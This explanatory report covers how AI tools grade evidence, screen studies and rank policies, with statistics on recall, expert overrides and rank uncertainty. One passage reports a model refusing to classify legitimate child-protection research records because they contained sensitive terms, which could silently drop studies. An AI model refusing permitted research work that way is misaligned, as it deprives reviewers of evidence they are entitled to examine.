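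Mistakes about attribution can change the score a lot, because a summary labeled as having strong attribution earns 95 points and one labeled as having weak or no attribution earns 20. The system reduces this effect by giving less weight to low-confidence labels. The model works from a summary of the report rather than the study design. If a ministry's evaluation confidently credits a scheme for a fall in unemployment, its summary could read like strong attribution even if the evaluation had no comparison group.

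Whether a model reaches the same conclusion as experts may matter more to a policy team than whether it gives the same grade. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) tested 24 models on 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, giving them the studies that the reviewers had used. The models had to choose among five answers: the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the effect was uncertain, or there was too little data. The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62.4% right. The questions are medical, and current models could well score higher because those tested date from 2025 or earlier.

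The models did worst when the correct answer was that the effect was uncertain, because they tended to give a definite answer that looked plausible. They also did worse as the reviewers' certainty in the evidence fell. Prompting them to consider study design and grade the evidence did not fix this. The kind of error matters more for policy than the score, because ministers' advisers most need help when the evidence is patchy.

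DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did. This comparison deserves less weight because the researchers had DeepSeek V3 itself decide which studies agreed, by answering the question from each study alone. If those answers already matched the expert answer, the model would likely do well when given all the studies together.

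Two other tests cover work that policy teams often use. *Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance in Assessing Health Economic Study Quality* compared a model with human reviewers on 110 papers, using a 26-item checklist. On a four-point rating scale, raw agreement reached 95.5% on one item, but kappa never rose above 0.43. When nearly every paper meets a requirement, two raters can agree without any skill by always giving the top score. Kappa reached 0.76 on one item when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no, though most items still fell short of moderate agreement. *Using Generative AI to Appraise the Quality of Medical Education Research Studies* tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 1,423 studies. Agreement was generally lowest on sampling, data analysis and the validity of the measures. The models also rated validity more generously than people did, which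 is worrying for education or welfare policy, where a study's result may depend on a questionnaire that nobody has properly tested.

### When the human grade is in doubt

All of these tests treat the human grade as the correct answer, but human graders often disagree. Rose and colleagues cite earlier studies in which two people agreed on risk of bias between 16% and 81% of the time. ChatGPT-4o's 50.7% falls within that range, so whether it is poor or respectable depends on how often people can agree.

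Gandhi and colleagues had a new human panel rate 50 trials that the original review authors had already rated. The panel rated 22% of the trials high risk, compared with 12% for the review authors. The same ChatGPT-o3 ratings had a kappa of 0.33 against the panel and 0.14 against the review authors, so the difference came from the human ratings.

Human reviewers sometimes have good reasons to disagree with an AI grade. Huang, Lai and colleagues found Cochrane reviewers who had accepted that a trial properly concealed its group assignments, although the paper did not mention it, because experienced investigators had run the trial. Huang and Lai's own reviewers relied strictly on the text. A model that does the same will be scored as wrong if the Cochrane judgments are the standard, and right if the Huang and Lai judgments are. A policy official who knows that an evaluation team is careful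 might make the same allowance as the Cochrane reviewers, and should write it down because nobody else could work it out from the documents.

Disagreement between people also limits how well a tool can score against human grades. Suppose a tool and a human grader each get 80% of yes-or-no judgements right, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they will agree on 68% of judgements, which understates the tool's 80% accuracy. Agreement can also overstate accuracy. If a tool has learned human graders' habits, including favouring famous journals, it could agree with them often while making the same mistakes.

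Disagreement among human reviewers does not explain the weakest results, because Wang, Murad and Rajjo kept only studies on which human teams agreed, and the models still did badly. But when a reviewer and a tool disagree about a single study, it helps to go back to the study, since the disagreement alone does not show which of them is wrong.

### Losing causal caution

The wording of an official's request can affect whether a model mentions that the evidence is weak. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four recent models six business scenarios in which two things were correlated but it was unclear whether one caused the other. In one, labour costs were 15% lower at firms that used AI, but differences in firm size or industry might have explained the gap. Okumura asked the models either to examine the data academically or to advise on a management decision,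 and ran each version 60 times per model.

The models named specific problems with the causal claim in 92% to 100% of responses when asked to examine the data, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for advice. Most of the advice responses that named problems came from a single scenario, which asked how the firm should judge the matter. When the question called for a recommendation or an explanation for management, only one response in 200 was cautious. Results were similar for GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

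The wording partly explains the contrast. The academic version told the models to consider causal relationships, which Okumura was scoring, and the advice version did not. A fairer reading is that the models could identify the problems but seldom mentioned them unprompted to someone who wanted a plan. The study also has one author, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored the responses, including its own, although Okumura's blind check of 50 scores agreed with Claude's scoring 90% of the time.

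A policy adviser can easily ask something like "Which of these schemes should we recommend, and how do I explain it to the minister?", which is close to the prompts that did worst. When Okumura followed up by asking the models to reconsider from the perspective of causal relationships, the share of cautious responses rose to between 73% and 100%. The follow-up is only one sentence, so policy teams should probably use it routinely. But it may not help them tell strong evidence from weak. Caution was the right answer in every scenario, so a model that doubted everything, including a sound randomised trial, would have scored perfectly.

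### Which parts of a grade to check first

A reviewer with limited time can check the mechanical parts of a grade last. These include the number of participants, the statistics on how much results vary and the arithmetic that combines the ratings. A spot check is usually enough, provided the tool took its numbers from the right table.

Reviewers should check risk of bias first, starting with the causal comparison. For example, if a study of heat pump loans compares households just above and just below an income limit, the reviewer should find out whether people could adjust their reported income to qualify. If they could, the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the loan, even if the paper describes its method flawlessly.

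The reviewer should next check for selective reporting, using a document the tool may not have had, such as the evaluation plan published before the results. If the plan listed energy bills as an outcome and the report covers only customer satisfaction, the grade is probably too high. The reviewer should also check delivery, meaning whether households received the loans on the planned terms.

The reviewer should then decide how well the evidence fits the decision. Loans that worked in a country with cheap electricity may not work in Britain, and only the department can say how many extra installations would justify the cost. The reviewer should settle that number before looking at the tool's grade, because otherwise it is tempting to choose one that the favoured policy meets.

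## How can experts control which evidence is included or excluded?

Experts can write the criteria for what counts as relevant, screen documents alongside the tool, read the ones it classifies with low confidence, check a sample of its exclusions, and add documents it never found. Most of this effort should go into checking exclusions. Reviewers will come across a wrongly included opinion piece about heat pump loans when they grade the evidence, and can remove it then, but they won't see a wrongly excluded trial unless they look for it.

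Researchers who test screening therefore focus on recall, the share of all relevant documents that screening keeps. They also report precision, the share of kept documents that are relevant, because a tool could get perfect recall by keeping everything. Recall varies a lot. *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry* gives published figures of roughly 46% to 98% for screening titles and abstracts, and *Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* reports 77% to 100% for three models across five reviews. A good result on one topic is weak evidence that a tool will do well on another. In The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*, Ella Flemyng of Cochrane says teams need to validate a tool in the specific review before using it there.

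### Writing the criteria first

The easiest control is to write down what counts as relevant before screening starts. *Transforming literature screening* concludes that a model's performance depends on how the model and the criteria interact, and people also struggle with vague criteria. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening*, Hilkenmeier, Stoltenberg and Stierle (2026) report that three people independently screened 249 records for a review and their agreement was only 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for chance much as kappa does. After they discussed the disagreements and refined the criteria, agreement rose to 0.82 on another 222 records.

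They then took 22 attempts to turn the criteria into instructions for a model. If they had skipped the first stage, they would have been tuning the model to match decisions they could not reproduce themselves.

A policy team can expect the same problem. The criterion "studies of financial support for heat pumps" doesn't specify whether to include tax relief, loans to landlords or surveys of what people say they would do. It is better to debate these choices while reviewing the first hundred documents than after the tool has excluded thousands.

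### Using AI as one of two screeners

In a careful systematic review, two people screen every record. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which trained screeners caught 87% of eligible studies alone and 97% in pairs. An AI tool can replace one of the two people. When the pair works in parallel, a record is kept if either screener selects it, whereas working in series requires both to select it. Working in parallel misses fewer eligible studies but leaves more records to read later.

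Sanghera and colleagues reran the searches for 23 Cochrane reviews and retrieved 119,695 records. Of these, 271 counted as eligible because the original reviewers had included them. Running GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in parallel correctly excluded 94% of the records but missed 17 eligible ones. Running Gemini 1.5 Pro and Sonnet in series excluded 99% but missed 84.

Four pairs of models missed no relevant records. All four ran in parallel and included GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the test, with instructions that pushed it heavily towards inclusion. The best pair correctly excluded 42% of the records. But GPT-3.5 alone also missed none and excluded about the same share. The second model in a parallel pair can only add records, so it contributed nothing here, and the perfect recall came from telling GPT-3.5 to be very cautious.

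The researchers tested pairs of a person and a model on only 800 records, because asking people to rescreen all 119,695 was not feasible. Three researchers working alone each kept between 72% and 78% of the eligible studies, while six person-model pairs kept all of them. The most precise of these pairs again used the cautious GPT-3.5, and its precision of 45.8% was the same as GPT-3.5's alone. The test combined decisions that people and models had made separately, so automation bias could not affect the results.

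This arrangement still requires a person to look at every record. It saves the second screener's time, which is a lot of time for Cochrane. A policy team that has always used one screener would save no time, but it would gain a second opinion.

### Excluding only when several models agree

Hilkenmeier and colleagues propose a way to reduce the reading further. Three models from different companies screen each record, and the workflow accepts their decision only if all three agree. People screen the records on which the models disagree. Before any of this, people screen 10% to 20% of the records, and the team abandons the method if the models do badly on that sample.

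The researchers tried this on six datasets, four of them from earlier studies. All three models agreed on about four in five records overall, but on only 57% in one dataset. Results on the records where all three agreed were better than those of majority voting on all records. However, this comparison favors full agreement because it leaves out many of the hardest cases, which would improve any method's results.

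In the team's own review, the models agreed on 402 of the 471 records in the sample and wrongly excluded one of the 50 relevant ones. The team had tuned the instructions on that sample, so the other 1,647 records on which the models agreed are a fairer test. There, the models wrongly excluded one of 187 relevant records, as judged by a single reviewer. This result comes from subtracting one published count from the other. It is impressive for models as old as GPT-4, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

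Few studies allow this kind of check. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues, in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 440 tests of language models on review tasks. In 99.8% of the tests, the researchers who ran them did not report setting aside the test data before tuning the model's instructions.

The results were less reassuring in two of the older datasets. Among the records on which all three models agreed, the models had wrongly excluded 12% of the relevant ones in one dataset and 15% in the other. Models can make the same mistakes, and their agreement then hides those mistakes from the people who are supposed to catch them.

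The rule for abandoning the method would not have helped, because both of those datasets meet its minimums of 0.8 for alpha and 0.9 for F1, a score that combines precision and recall with equal weight. The only dataset that fails is one where the models missed no relevant records but kept too many irrelevant ones. A team that cares most about wrongly excluded records should add a separate minimum for recall.

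In Hilkenmeier and colleagues' review, the 396 remaining records were uncertain and needed human judgement. A research assistant read them without seeing the models' answers and disagreed with the majority of the models on 120. A subject expert then helped to decide. The researchers say the method cut the number of human decisions by over 70%, but they count only two of the three people who screened the initial sample. Counting all three gives a reduction of about 62%.

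Teams can also look for uncertainty within a single model. In *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews*, Sciurti, Migliara and colleagues (2025) had three small models rate each record on a numerical scale. A team could use such ratings to pick out the records scored near the middle of the scale and read those itself.

A model may also refuse to classify a record. Gemini Pro 1.0 refused to classify 15 of Hilkenmeier and colleagues' records because they contained terms such as "incest" and "child trafficking". If the software treated a refusal as an exclusion, a review of child protection policy could lose some of its most important studies. Sanghera and colleagues counted repeated refusals as votes to include, which is safer.

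### How far otto-SR's results go

The boldest claims for automated screening concern otto-SR, a system led by Christian Cao at the University of Toronto. His May 2026 conference abstract, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, reports that otto-SR reproduced and updated 12 Cochrane reviews in two days, working through 146,276 citations. It wrongly excluded a median of 0 studies per review. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, though some of the extra studies may be newer than those reviews. In a separate test on five reviews, it kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for human researchers.

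Although the median number of wrongly excluded studies was 0, some of the 12 reviews did lose studies. The interquartile range was 0 to 0.25, which means that nine reviews lost none and three lost at least one each, if the quartiles were calculated in the most common way. The median doesn't show how many studies those three lost, or whether the missing studies mattered.

According to the revised preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, two people reviewed every discrepancy and verified the screening and extraction behind the new results. The first version's abstract, reprinted by infoDOCKET (2025), claimed that language models could do reviews "autonomously" and with "superhuman performance". The revised abstract uses neither phrase, though Cao's conference abstract still calls the performance superhuman.

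Independent criticism so far concerns the scope of the claims, because few outsiders have been able to test the system. Justin Clark of Bond University complained to *Nature* that it "only does two of the big tasks of a review" (quoted in Price, 2025, *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*). Its developers have since added risk-of-bias assessment, but Clark's point about searching still matters. A system that doesn't run the search can have no wrongful exclusions even when important studies are missing from the set it receives. *Why can't epidemiology be automated (yet)?* describes the result as the developers' claim and points out that their comparison with 12 years of human work assumes one year per review. A librarian writing in UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR* could not assess the tool in July 2025 because they had no access, and the page lists it as still unreleased in 2026.

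The results are good enough to take seriously, and they come from newer models than most published tests used. But a policy department can't yet test the system on its own documents, which would matter most to it.

### What a sample of exclusions can prove

A department that lets a tool exclude documents on its own can later read a random sample of the excluded documents. If the tool excludes 5,000 documents, and the department reads 300 of them and finds none relevant, this seems like strong evidence that the tool missed very few relevant documents.

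If 1% of the excluded documents were relevant, a random sample of 300 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049). The department can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below about 1%. A quick way to get this limit is to divide 3 by the sample size. But 1% of 5,000 is 50 documents. If the department has 40 relevant documents among those the tool kept, then:

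lowest plausible recall = 40 ÷ (40 + 50) = 44%

The tool may have missed nothing, but the sample can't rule out that it missed more than half of the relevant evidence. Even a small error rate among the exclusions can mean many missed documents when the excluded pile is large and relevant documents are rare.

If even one of the 300 documents is relevant, the estimated number of relevant documents in the whole pile is about 17, and the 95% limit rises to about 79.

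Larger samples raise the minimum recall only slowly. If the department read 1,000 excluded documents and found no relevant ones, the upper limit on missed documents would fall to about 15, and recall would be at least 73%. To be confident that recall was at least 90%, it would have to read about 2,250, nearly half of the excluded documents, and find no relevant ones.

The same problem affects a real review of public policy. In *Using GPT‐4 for Title and Abstract Screening in a Literature Review*, Rubinstein, Grant and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to screen evaluations of US federal and state policies on the opioid crisis. Of 43,480 articles with abstracts, it recommended excluding 41,742. Two people read a random sample of 100 exclusions and found no mistakes, which put the upper limit on the share of mistaken exclusions at about 4%. The team then reviewed the articles GPT-4 had kept and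 found 608 worth pursuing.

If 4% of the 41,742 exclusions were wrong, GPT-4 missed about 1,670 relevant articles, so recall could have been as low as 27%. The team had decided in advance to accept errors in up to 10% of exclusions. At that rate, GPT-4 would have missed about 4,170 relevant articles and kept 608, for a recall of 13%. The paper's abstract states that GPT-4 wrongly excluded 417 articles, but that figure is 1% of the exclusions, not a count of errors. Finding no errors in a sample of 100 exclusions is not enough to show that the error rate was below 1%.

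GPT-4 may well have done a good job. In an earlier check of 150 exclusions, the reviewers found one subtle mistake. The team estimates that GPT-4 also saved about 30 working days, but warns that a review that needs every eligible study might require a lower error rate. Still, anyone who sets a limit on errors should set it on recall, because recall determines how much evidence is missed.

Targeted checks find more mistakes for the same amount of reading. The department could read every excluded document on which the models disagreed or gave a borderline rating. Suppose there are 500 of these and 12 are relevant, which brings the department's total to 52 relevant documents. If it also reads a random 300 of the other 4,500 and finds nothing, up to 45 could still be missing, so recall is at least 54%. This lower bound is only a little higher than before, even though the department has probably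 recovered most of what the tool missed. The department also has to keep the two samples separate, because the error rate among borderline cases is a poor guide to the rate among clear ones.

A better way to test recall is to check how many documents the tool keeps from a set the team already knows is relevant, such as those in an older review. If it keeps all 30 of them, the team can be 95% confident that recall is at least about 90%, because a tool with 90% recall would keep all 30 only 4% of the time. Checking 30 documents takes far less work than reading 2,250 exclusions. However, the 30 have to resemble the relevant documents the team doesn't know about. Famous studies with clear abstracts are probably easier to recognise than a council's evaluation of a local scheme. The team also has to leave these documents out when it tunes the tool's instructions.

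### Adding documents the search missed

None of these checks can find a document that the search never returned. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M University's medical library, told The New Republic that AI tools create a false sense that everything has been searched, when they can't access all the databases. Policy Atlas searches two large databases, but an unpublished evaluation may not be in either.

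Documents can also drop out because they have no abstract. Sanghera and colleagues removed 8,604 records for this reason, and 2,375 records in the opioid review lacked the text GPT-4 needed. This matters more for policy than for medicine because ministry and council reports often lack a standard abstract.

An expert who knows of a missing evaluation should be able to add it, but it should then go through the same screening and grading as everything else. Otherwise the list will drift towards work by people the expert happens to know. It also helps to find out why the search missed the evaluation. Suppose an expert names ten evaluations of heat pump schemes and the search found only seven. If the three missing evaluations all call the technology "low-carbon heating", adding that phrase to the search may find others that none of the experts know about, whereas adding the three by hand would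 not.

### Changing a criterion or overriding one decision

An expert who disagrees with an exclusion can override that one decision or change the rule behind it. Overriding is right when the tool has misapplied a sound rule, for example by excluding a trial as "not about heat pumps" because the abstract calls them "ground-source systems". If the expert thinks the rule itself is wrong, the expert should change it and apply the new rule to every document.

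Suppose the tool excluded a Norwegian study because the criteria allow only UK evidence, and an expert wants it back because Norway has long experience with heat pumps. That argument also applies to other Norwegian studies, including any that found the policy didn't work, so the expert should change the country criterion and rerun the screening. Rubinstein and colleagues similarly adjusted their criteria slightly after the first test, then had GPT-4 screen the whole database.

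Nesta's early plan would have let experts suggest types of evidence to include or exclude. Control over criteria like these is safer to offer first than control over individual studies, because an expert can't remove one inconvenient study without also affecting others like it.

### How selective exclusion can steer a conclusion

An expert can change a policy's apparent effect by removing a few studies, each for a reason that sounds fair. The table shows six hypothetical studies of heat pump loans. In this example, a department will support the loans only if they lead to at least five extra installations per 100 households.

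| Invented study | Households | Share of cost the loan covered | Extra installations per 100 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural Scotland | 400 | All | 1 |
| Ireland | 1,800 | All | 4 |
| Netherlands | 2,500 | All | 3 |
| Norway | 350 | All | 9 |
| English city | 900 | Part | 6 |
| France | 1,200 | Part | 1 |

The simple average is 4.0, so the policy fails. An expert who likes loans excludes the Scottish study because it is too small and the French one because the loan covered only part of the cost. The average of the other four is 5.5, so the policy passes.

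Both reasons are respectable, but the Norwegian study is even smaller than the Scottish one, and the loan in the English city also covered only part of the cost. If the expert had applied the two reasons to every study, only Ireland and the Netherlands would remain, with an average of 3.5. The same reasons that pushed the estimate up when the expert used them selectively push it down when everyone follows them. (An average of two studies is fragile, which might be a good argument against making the criteria so strict.)

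The expert may be acting in good faith. People tend to look harder for flaws in a study whose result surprises them, and they usually find some.

How excluding evidence affects a policy's evidence score depends on the tool's rules. Policy Atlas takes the highest score in a theme, so excluding weak studies would rarely raise a policy's score, but excluding the best document about a competing policy could lower that policy's score.

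Changing the set of studies can also alter conclusions in real reviews. When Cao's team reran the 12 Cochrane reviews, two gained a statistically significant result and one lost one, even though no one was trying to influence the results. Differences in the extracted data may have contributed to these changes.

Systematic reviews partly guard against this by listing studies that looked relevant but were excluded, with the reason for each (UBC Wiki). A policy tool could keep a similar record of every manual change, including who made it, which criterion they used, and whether they had already seen the study's result. In the example, a colleague who read "too small" next to the Scottish study could sort the table by size and notice the Norwegian study within a minute.

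The tool should also calculate the result without the manual changes and show both results side by side. Here the department would see 4.0 next to 5.5 and know that its decision depended on two exclusions. It could then apply the stated reasons for those exclusions to every study and get 3.5. The department can use a gap between results to decide which exclusions to examine, but a gap does not prove bias, since removing a fraudulent study ought to change the result.

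To show what an expert changed, the tool has to save its original decisions. The New Republic reports that some AI tools select different studies when someone repeats the same question, so a new run could differ from the original even if the expert changed nothing.

An expert can still steer the result through the criteria, for example by proposing a minimum sample size that removes studies they dislike. Fixing the criteria before anyone sees the results prevents most of this. If the team has a good reason to change a criterion later, it should record the date and the reason, and show the ranking under both versions.

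## How can experts re-rank the policies an AI tool has ranked?

Experts can change the inputs behind a ranking, such as an evidence grade, an impact estimate or the weight each one gets, and let the tool recalculate the order. They can also move policies by hand. Changing the inputs is usually better because it leaves a reason that colleagues can check, and the change still applies when new studies are added. Moving a policy by hand makes sense when an expert knows something that none of the inputs measures, although adding the missing input may be even better.

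### Changing the inputs

Suppose a tool scores policies from 1 to 5 on impact and on strength of evidence, and ranks them by a weighted average. Policy A scores 3 for impact and 5 for evidence, while policy B scores 5 for impact and 2 for evidence. If *w* is the share of the weight that goes to impact, then:

A = 3w + 5(1 − w) = 5 − 2w

B = 5w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 3w

With equal weights, A leads by 4.0 to 3.5. The totals are equal when *w*, the weight on impact, is 0.6, and B leads when *w* is higher.

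An expert might discover that A's evidence score depends on a mislabelled document and cut the score from 5 to 3. A's total then falls to 3.0 whatever the weights are, and B leads as long as impact has more than a third of the weight. One mislabelled document can easily inflate a score in Policy Atlas because, as Nesta explains, a theme's score starts from its strongest document. Anyone who doubts the correction can open the document and check.

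The expert could also put B first by raising the weight on impact to 0.7. Choosing that weight means judging how much risk the department should take for a bigger effect, and ministers may want to make that judgement themselves.

If the expert simply drags B above A, nobody can tell which of these they meant. The move also commits them to other rankings they may not have considered. If all the scores are right, putting B first means giving impact more than 60% of the weight. At that weight, a policy that scores 4 for impact and 3 for evidence has to rank above one that scores 2 and 5. An expert who wants B above A but rejects that second ordering is either being inconsistent or considering something the scores leave out, and it is worth asking them which.

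The weighted average also treats strong evidence as a benefit in itself, and no choice of weights fixes this. If the blueprint's nutrition lessons scored 1 for impact and 5 for evidence, equal weights would give them 3.0, the same as a policy with 3 on both. But strong evidence that a policy doesn't work is a reason to reject it. A department would do better to rank policies by impact and require a minimum evidence score, or to show how far the true impact could be from the estimate.

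In the first version of Policy Atlas, a weighted average would also have counted the evidence twice, because Nesta defined the top impact score as strong causal evidence.

### Scoring policies on several criteria

Multi-criteria decision analysis extends this method to any number of criteria. An analyst puts the policies in rows and the criteria in columns, scores every policy on every criterion, and combines each policy's scores using agreed weights.

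In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025) did this for 13 climate policies that American local governments consider. They had GPT-4 score each policy from 1 to 10 on 11 criteria. Nine concerned quality of life, such as health, convenience and aesthetics. The other two were how much the policy would cut emissions and how well it would help a place adapt to climate change. They combined the scores with a method called TOPSIS, which ranks policies higher if they are close to an imaginary policy with the best score on every criterion and far from an imaginary policy with the worst.

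All 11 criteria had equal weight, so quality of life received 82% of the total weight and the two climate criteria 18%, even though the comparison was of climate policies. Electric vehicles for the council's own fleet ranked seventh when all 11 criteria were combined, but second when only the two climate criteria were used. The same change moved "complete streets", which make room for walking, cycling and buses, from first to joint fourth. An expert could therefore change the order a lot without disputing any scores, just by splitting one criterion into three. The team should agree on the list of criteria before anyone sees a ranking.

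Weights also depend on how much the options differ. In the obesity blueprint extract, five-year costs range from £0.2 million to £42 billion, so cost deserves a lot of weight. If every option cost between £0.2 million and £0.5 million, cost would deserve almost none. It is therefore better to ask experts whether they would rather move from the most expensive option to the cheapest or from the least fair to the fairest. Asking whether cost is "more important" than fairness ignores the size of these differences.

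The table is useful to a reviewer mainly because it shows where a disagreement comes from. GPT-4 gave energy efficiency programmes for buildings 8 out of 10 for aesthetics, while the human assessors in the same project gave them 1 out of 5. GPT-4 explained each of its scores, so an expert could read the reason for the 8 and correct that one number.

### Using a Delphi panel

When experts disagree about a score, a department can use a Delphi panel. Each expert gives a rating anonymously, a coordinator shares the spread of ratings and the reasons behind them, and everyone rates again, often for two or three rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior professor to settle the matter by speaking first. Nesta's blueprint panel also began with independent scores, but then discussed them as a group.

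Suppose five experts rate the feasibility of a heat pump loan scheme out of 10 and give it 8, 8, 7, 7 and 2. The average, 6.4, doesn't show why one expert rated it so low. In the second round, they all read that this expert thinks the region has too few qualified installers. If that's true, the other four should probably lower their ratings. If the region has just trained several hundred installers, the fifth should raise theirs.

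Ratings can also converge because panelists get tired of disagreeing with the rest, so a panel can agree and still be wrong. The coordinator should therefore keep the first-round ratings and record which reasons changed people's minds.

### Combining the experts' orders with the AI's

Experts sometimes rank policies without scoring them. Suppose an AI tool ranks five other policies, and three experts then give their own rankings.

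| Ranked by | Order | Pairs reversed from the AI's order | Kendall's tau with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI tool | A B C D E | – | – |
| Expert 1 | B A C E D | 2 | 0.6 |
| Expert 2 | B C A D E | 2 | 0.6 |
| Expert 3 | A B D C E | 1 | 0.8 |

Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are by looking at every pair of items:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) ÷ all pairs

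Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones. Five policies make ten pairs. Expert 1 reverses two pairs, A–B and D–E, and keeps the other eight in the same order, so tau is (8 − 2) ÷ 10, or 0.6.

Expert 2 also gets 0.6, but if a department can afford only two policies, Expert 1 would fund A and B, the AI's top two, while Expert 2 would fund B and C. A swap at the bottom of the list lowers tau as much as a swap at the top, so the department should also check how many of the top choices match.

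The department can combine the experts' rankings with a Borda count, in which each expert gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to their second, and so on down to 0. The totals are 9 for A, 11 for B, 6 for C, 3 for D and 1 for E. The group's order is B, A, C, D, E, which differs from the AI's only in the order of the top two.

The department could also count the AI's list as a vote. That list gives A 4 points and B 3, so B's lead shrinks by one point each time the list is counted. If it counts as much as two experts, A and B tie at 17. A overtakes B only if the list counts for more than two experts, and a department would need good evidence of the tool's accuracy to justify that. If the experts saw the AI's list before making their own, it has already had some influence on the result.

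One weakness of the Borda count that matters in government is that the result can depend on policies nobody would put first. If lawyers rule out C and the department recounts with 3 points for first place, B has 8 points and A has 7. Giving the AI's list only slightly more weight than one expert's list would now put A first, although no one has changed their mind about A or B.

Experts can also manipulate the count. Expert 3, who wants A to win, could list B last, as A D C E B. B's total would then fall to 8, and A would win with 9. Two of the three experts would still prefer B to A, so comparing the two directly would reveal the problem. Publishing each expert's ranking would discourage this tactic.

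### When neighbouring ranks mean nothing

All of this assumes that the differences between policies are real. If the impact estimates are uncertain, the ranks are uncertain too. Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues (2024), in *csranks*, explain how to work out which ranks an item could plausibly hold, using countries' school test results as their example. The method compares each item with every other and calculates a range for each difference. It widens these ranges because a long list involves many comparisons, and some would look significant by luck. Then, for a list of *p* items:

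best plausible rank = 1 + number of items that are clearly better

worst plausible rank = p − number of items that are clearly worse

The table applies this to five invented policies for increasing heat pump installations. Each estimate has a standard error of 1, and the errors are independent. To be 95% confident about all five ranks at once, two policies need to be about 3.9 installations apart before one counts as clearly better. (For a single pair tested alone, 2.8 would be enough.)

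| Invented policy | Extra installations per 100 households | Plausible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 12 | 1 |
| Loans | 7.5 | 2 to 4 |
| Tax relief | 7 | 2 to 4 |
| Free home surveys | 6 | 2 to 4 |
| Advertising | 1.5 | 5 |

Grants are clearly first and advertising is clearly last, but the order of the other three could be due to chance. The department would lose nothing by showing three tiers instead of five places. An expert who moves tax relief above loans would not contradict the evidence, and the department can reasonably decide between them on cost or fairness.

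The same method can list every policy that might belong in the top two, which here means every policy except advertising. A department with money for two policies should be fairly confident about grants, but the numbers are little help in choosing the second.

Policies can't always be sorted cleanly into tiers. If the estimates were 12, 10, 8, 6 and 4, the first policy would be clearly better than the third, but no policy would be clearly better than the one just below it. Any line between tiers would separate two policies, neither of which is clearly better. Showing each policy's range of plausible ranks would be more honest.

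Long lists make the problem worse, especially when there is little data on each item. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues re-examined rankings of American areas by intergenerational mobility (how far children's economic position depends on their parents') in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods*. For the 50 most populous commuting zones, the plausible ranks covered a narrow range. The rankings became much less informative when they included all the zones, or when they compared counties and smaller neighbourhoods. A policy tool that returns dozens of themes, many with only one or two good studies, is probably closer to the second case.

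Ranking policies by their chance of being the best can be misleading too. Network meta-analyses in medicine often report this probability for each treatment. Suppose three well-studied policies each have an estimated effect of 6 with a standard error of 0.5, and a barely studied one has an estimate of 5 with a standard error of 4. Assuming normal distributions, the barely studied policy has about a 36% chance of being best, compared with 21% for each of the others, but it also has about a 56% chance of being worst. It would rank first by chance of being best, mainly because its estimate is so uncertain.

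Evidence grades add uncertainty to a ranking because assessors can grade the same evidence differently. Battain, Lamiani and colleagues (2026), in *An exploratory descriptive survey on the use of GRADE and CINeMA*, surveyed 13 trained assessors who had graded network meta-analyses by hand with GRADE and with CINeMA, a partly automated web tool. In the underlying comparison of the two methods, agreement between assessors ranged from 0.49 with GRADE to 0.73 with CINeMA, where 1 is perfect, but it was only slight when they used CINeMA on a large, complex network. Assessors found CINeMA faster, but the automation made it harder for them to understand how it reached a grade. If a one-point difference in grade decides which of two policies ranks higher, a different assessor might have produced the opposite order.

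Ranks can also depend on value judgements. *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare* (2026) reports the ranks that each of the 50 largest commuting zones could hold under a range of value judgements, allowing for sampling error. A policy tool could similarly report the ranks each policy could hold under a range of weights. In the first example, if ministers would accept any weight on impact between 0.5 and 0.7, either A or B could come first. The tool should show them as tied and let ministers decide how much risk to take.

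### How AI rankings compare with people's

Bina and colleagues compared GPT-4's ranking of climate policies with one based on scores from members of their own lab. The lab members were mostly students, with a few faculty, and the researchers describe them as well informed but not expert. Eleven policies appear in both rankings, and both put the same four at the top. The researchers conclude that the rankings roughly agree and that GPT-4's scores can serve as a starting point for discussion.

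The published human and GPT-4 rankings put 12 of the 55 pairs of policies in opposite order, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.56. But 11 of those 12 reversals are among the bottom seven policies, which make only 21 pairs. Shuffling those seven at random would reverse about as many. Food rescue programmes, for example, came fifth on the human list and tenth on GPT-4's.

The two rankings also aren't fully comparable, because the lab members scored only the nine quality-of-life criteria and their final order combined nine ranking methods. When both lists use the same nine criteria and TOPSIS, 15 pairs are reversed and tau falls to 0.45. GPT-4 therefore picked the same shortlist as the lab members but didn't help order the rest. It is an old model, and newer ones may do better.

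Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, had three experts rank policy proposals without knowing who or what had written them. They took ten papers on Chinese social security, removed the recommendations, and had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 write new ones from the rest of the text. For each paper, the experts ranked the two AI versions and the human researchers' original. On average, they put DeepSeek-R1 first for nine of the ten papers and the human researchers first for the other. GPT-4o came last for nine.

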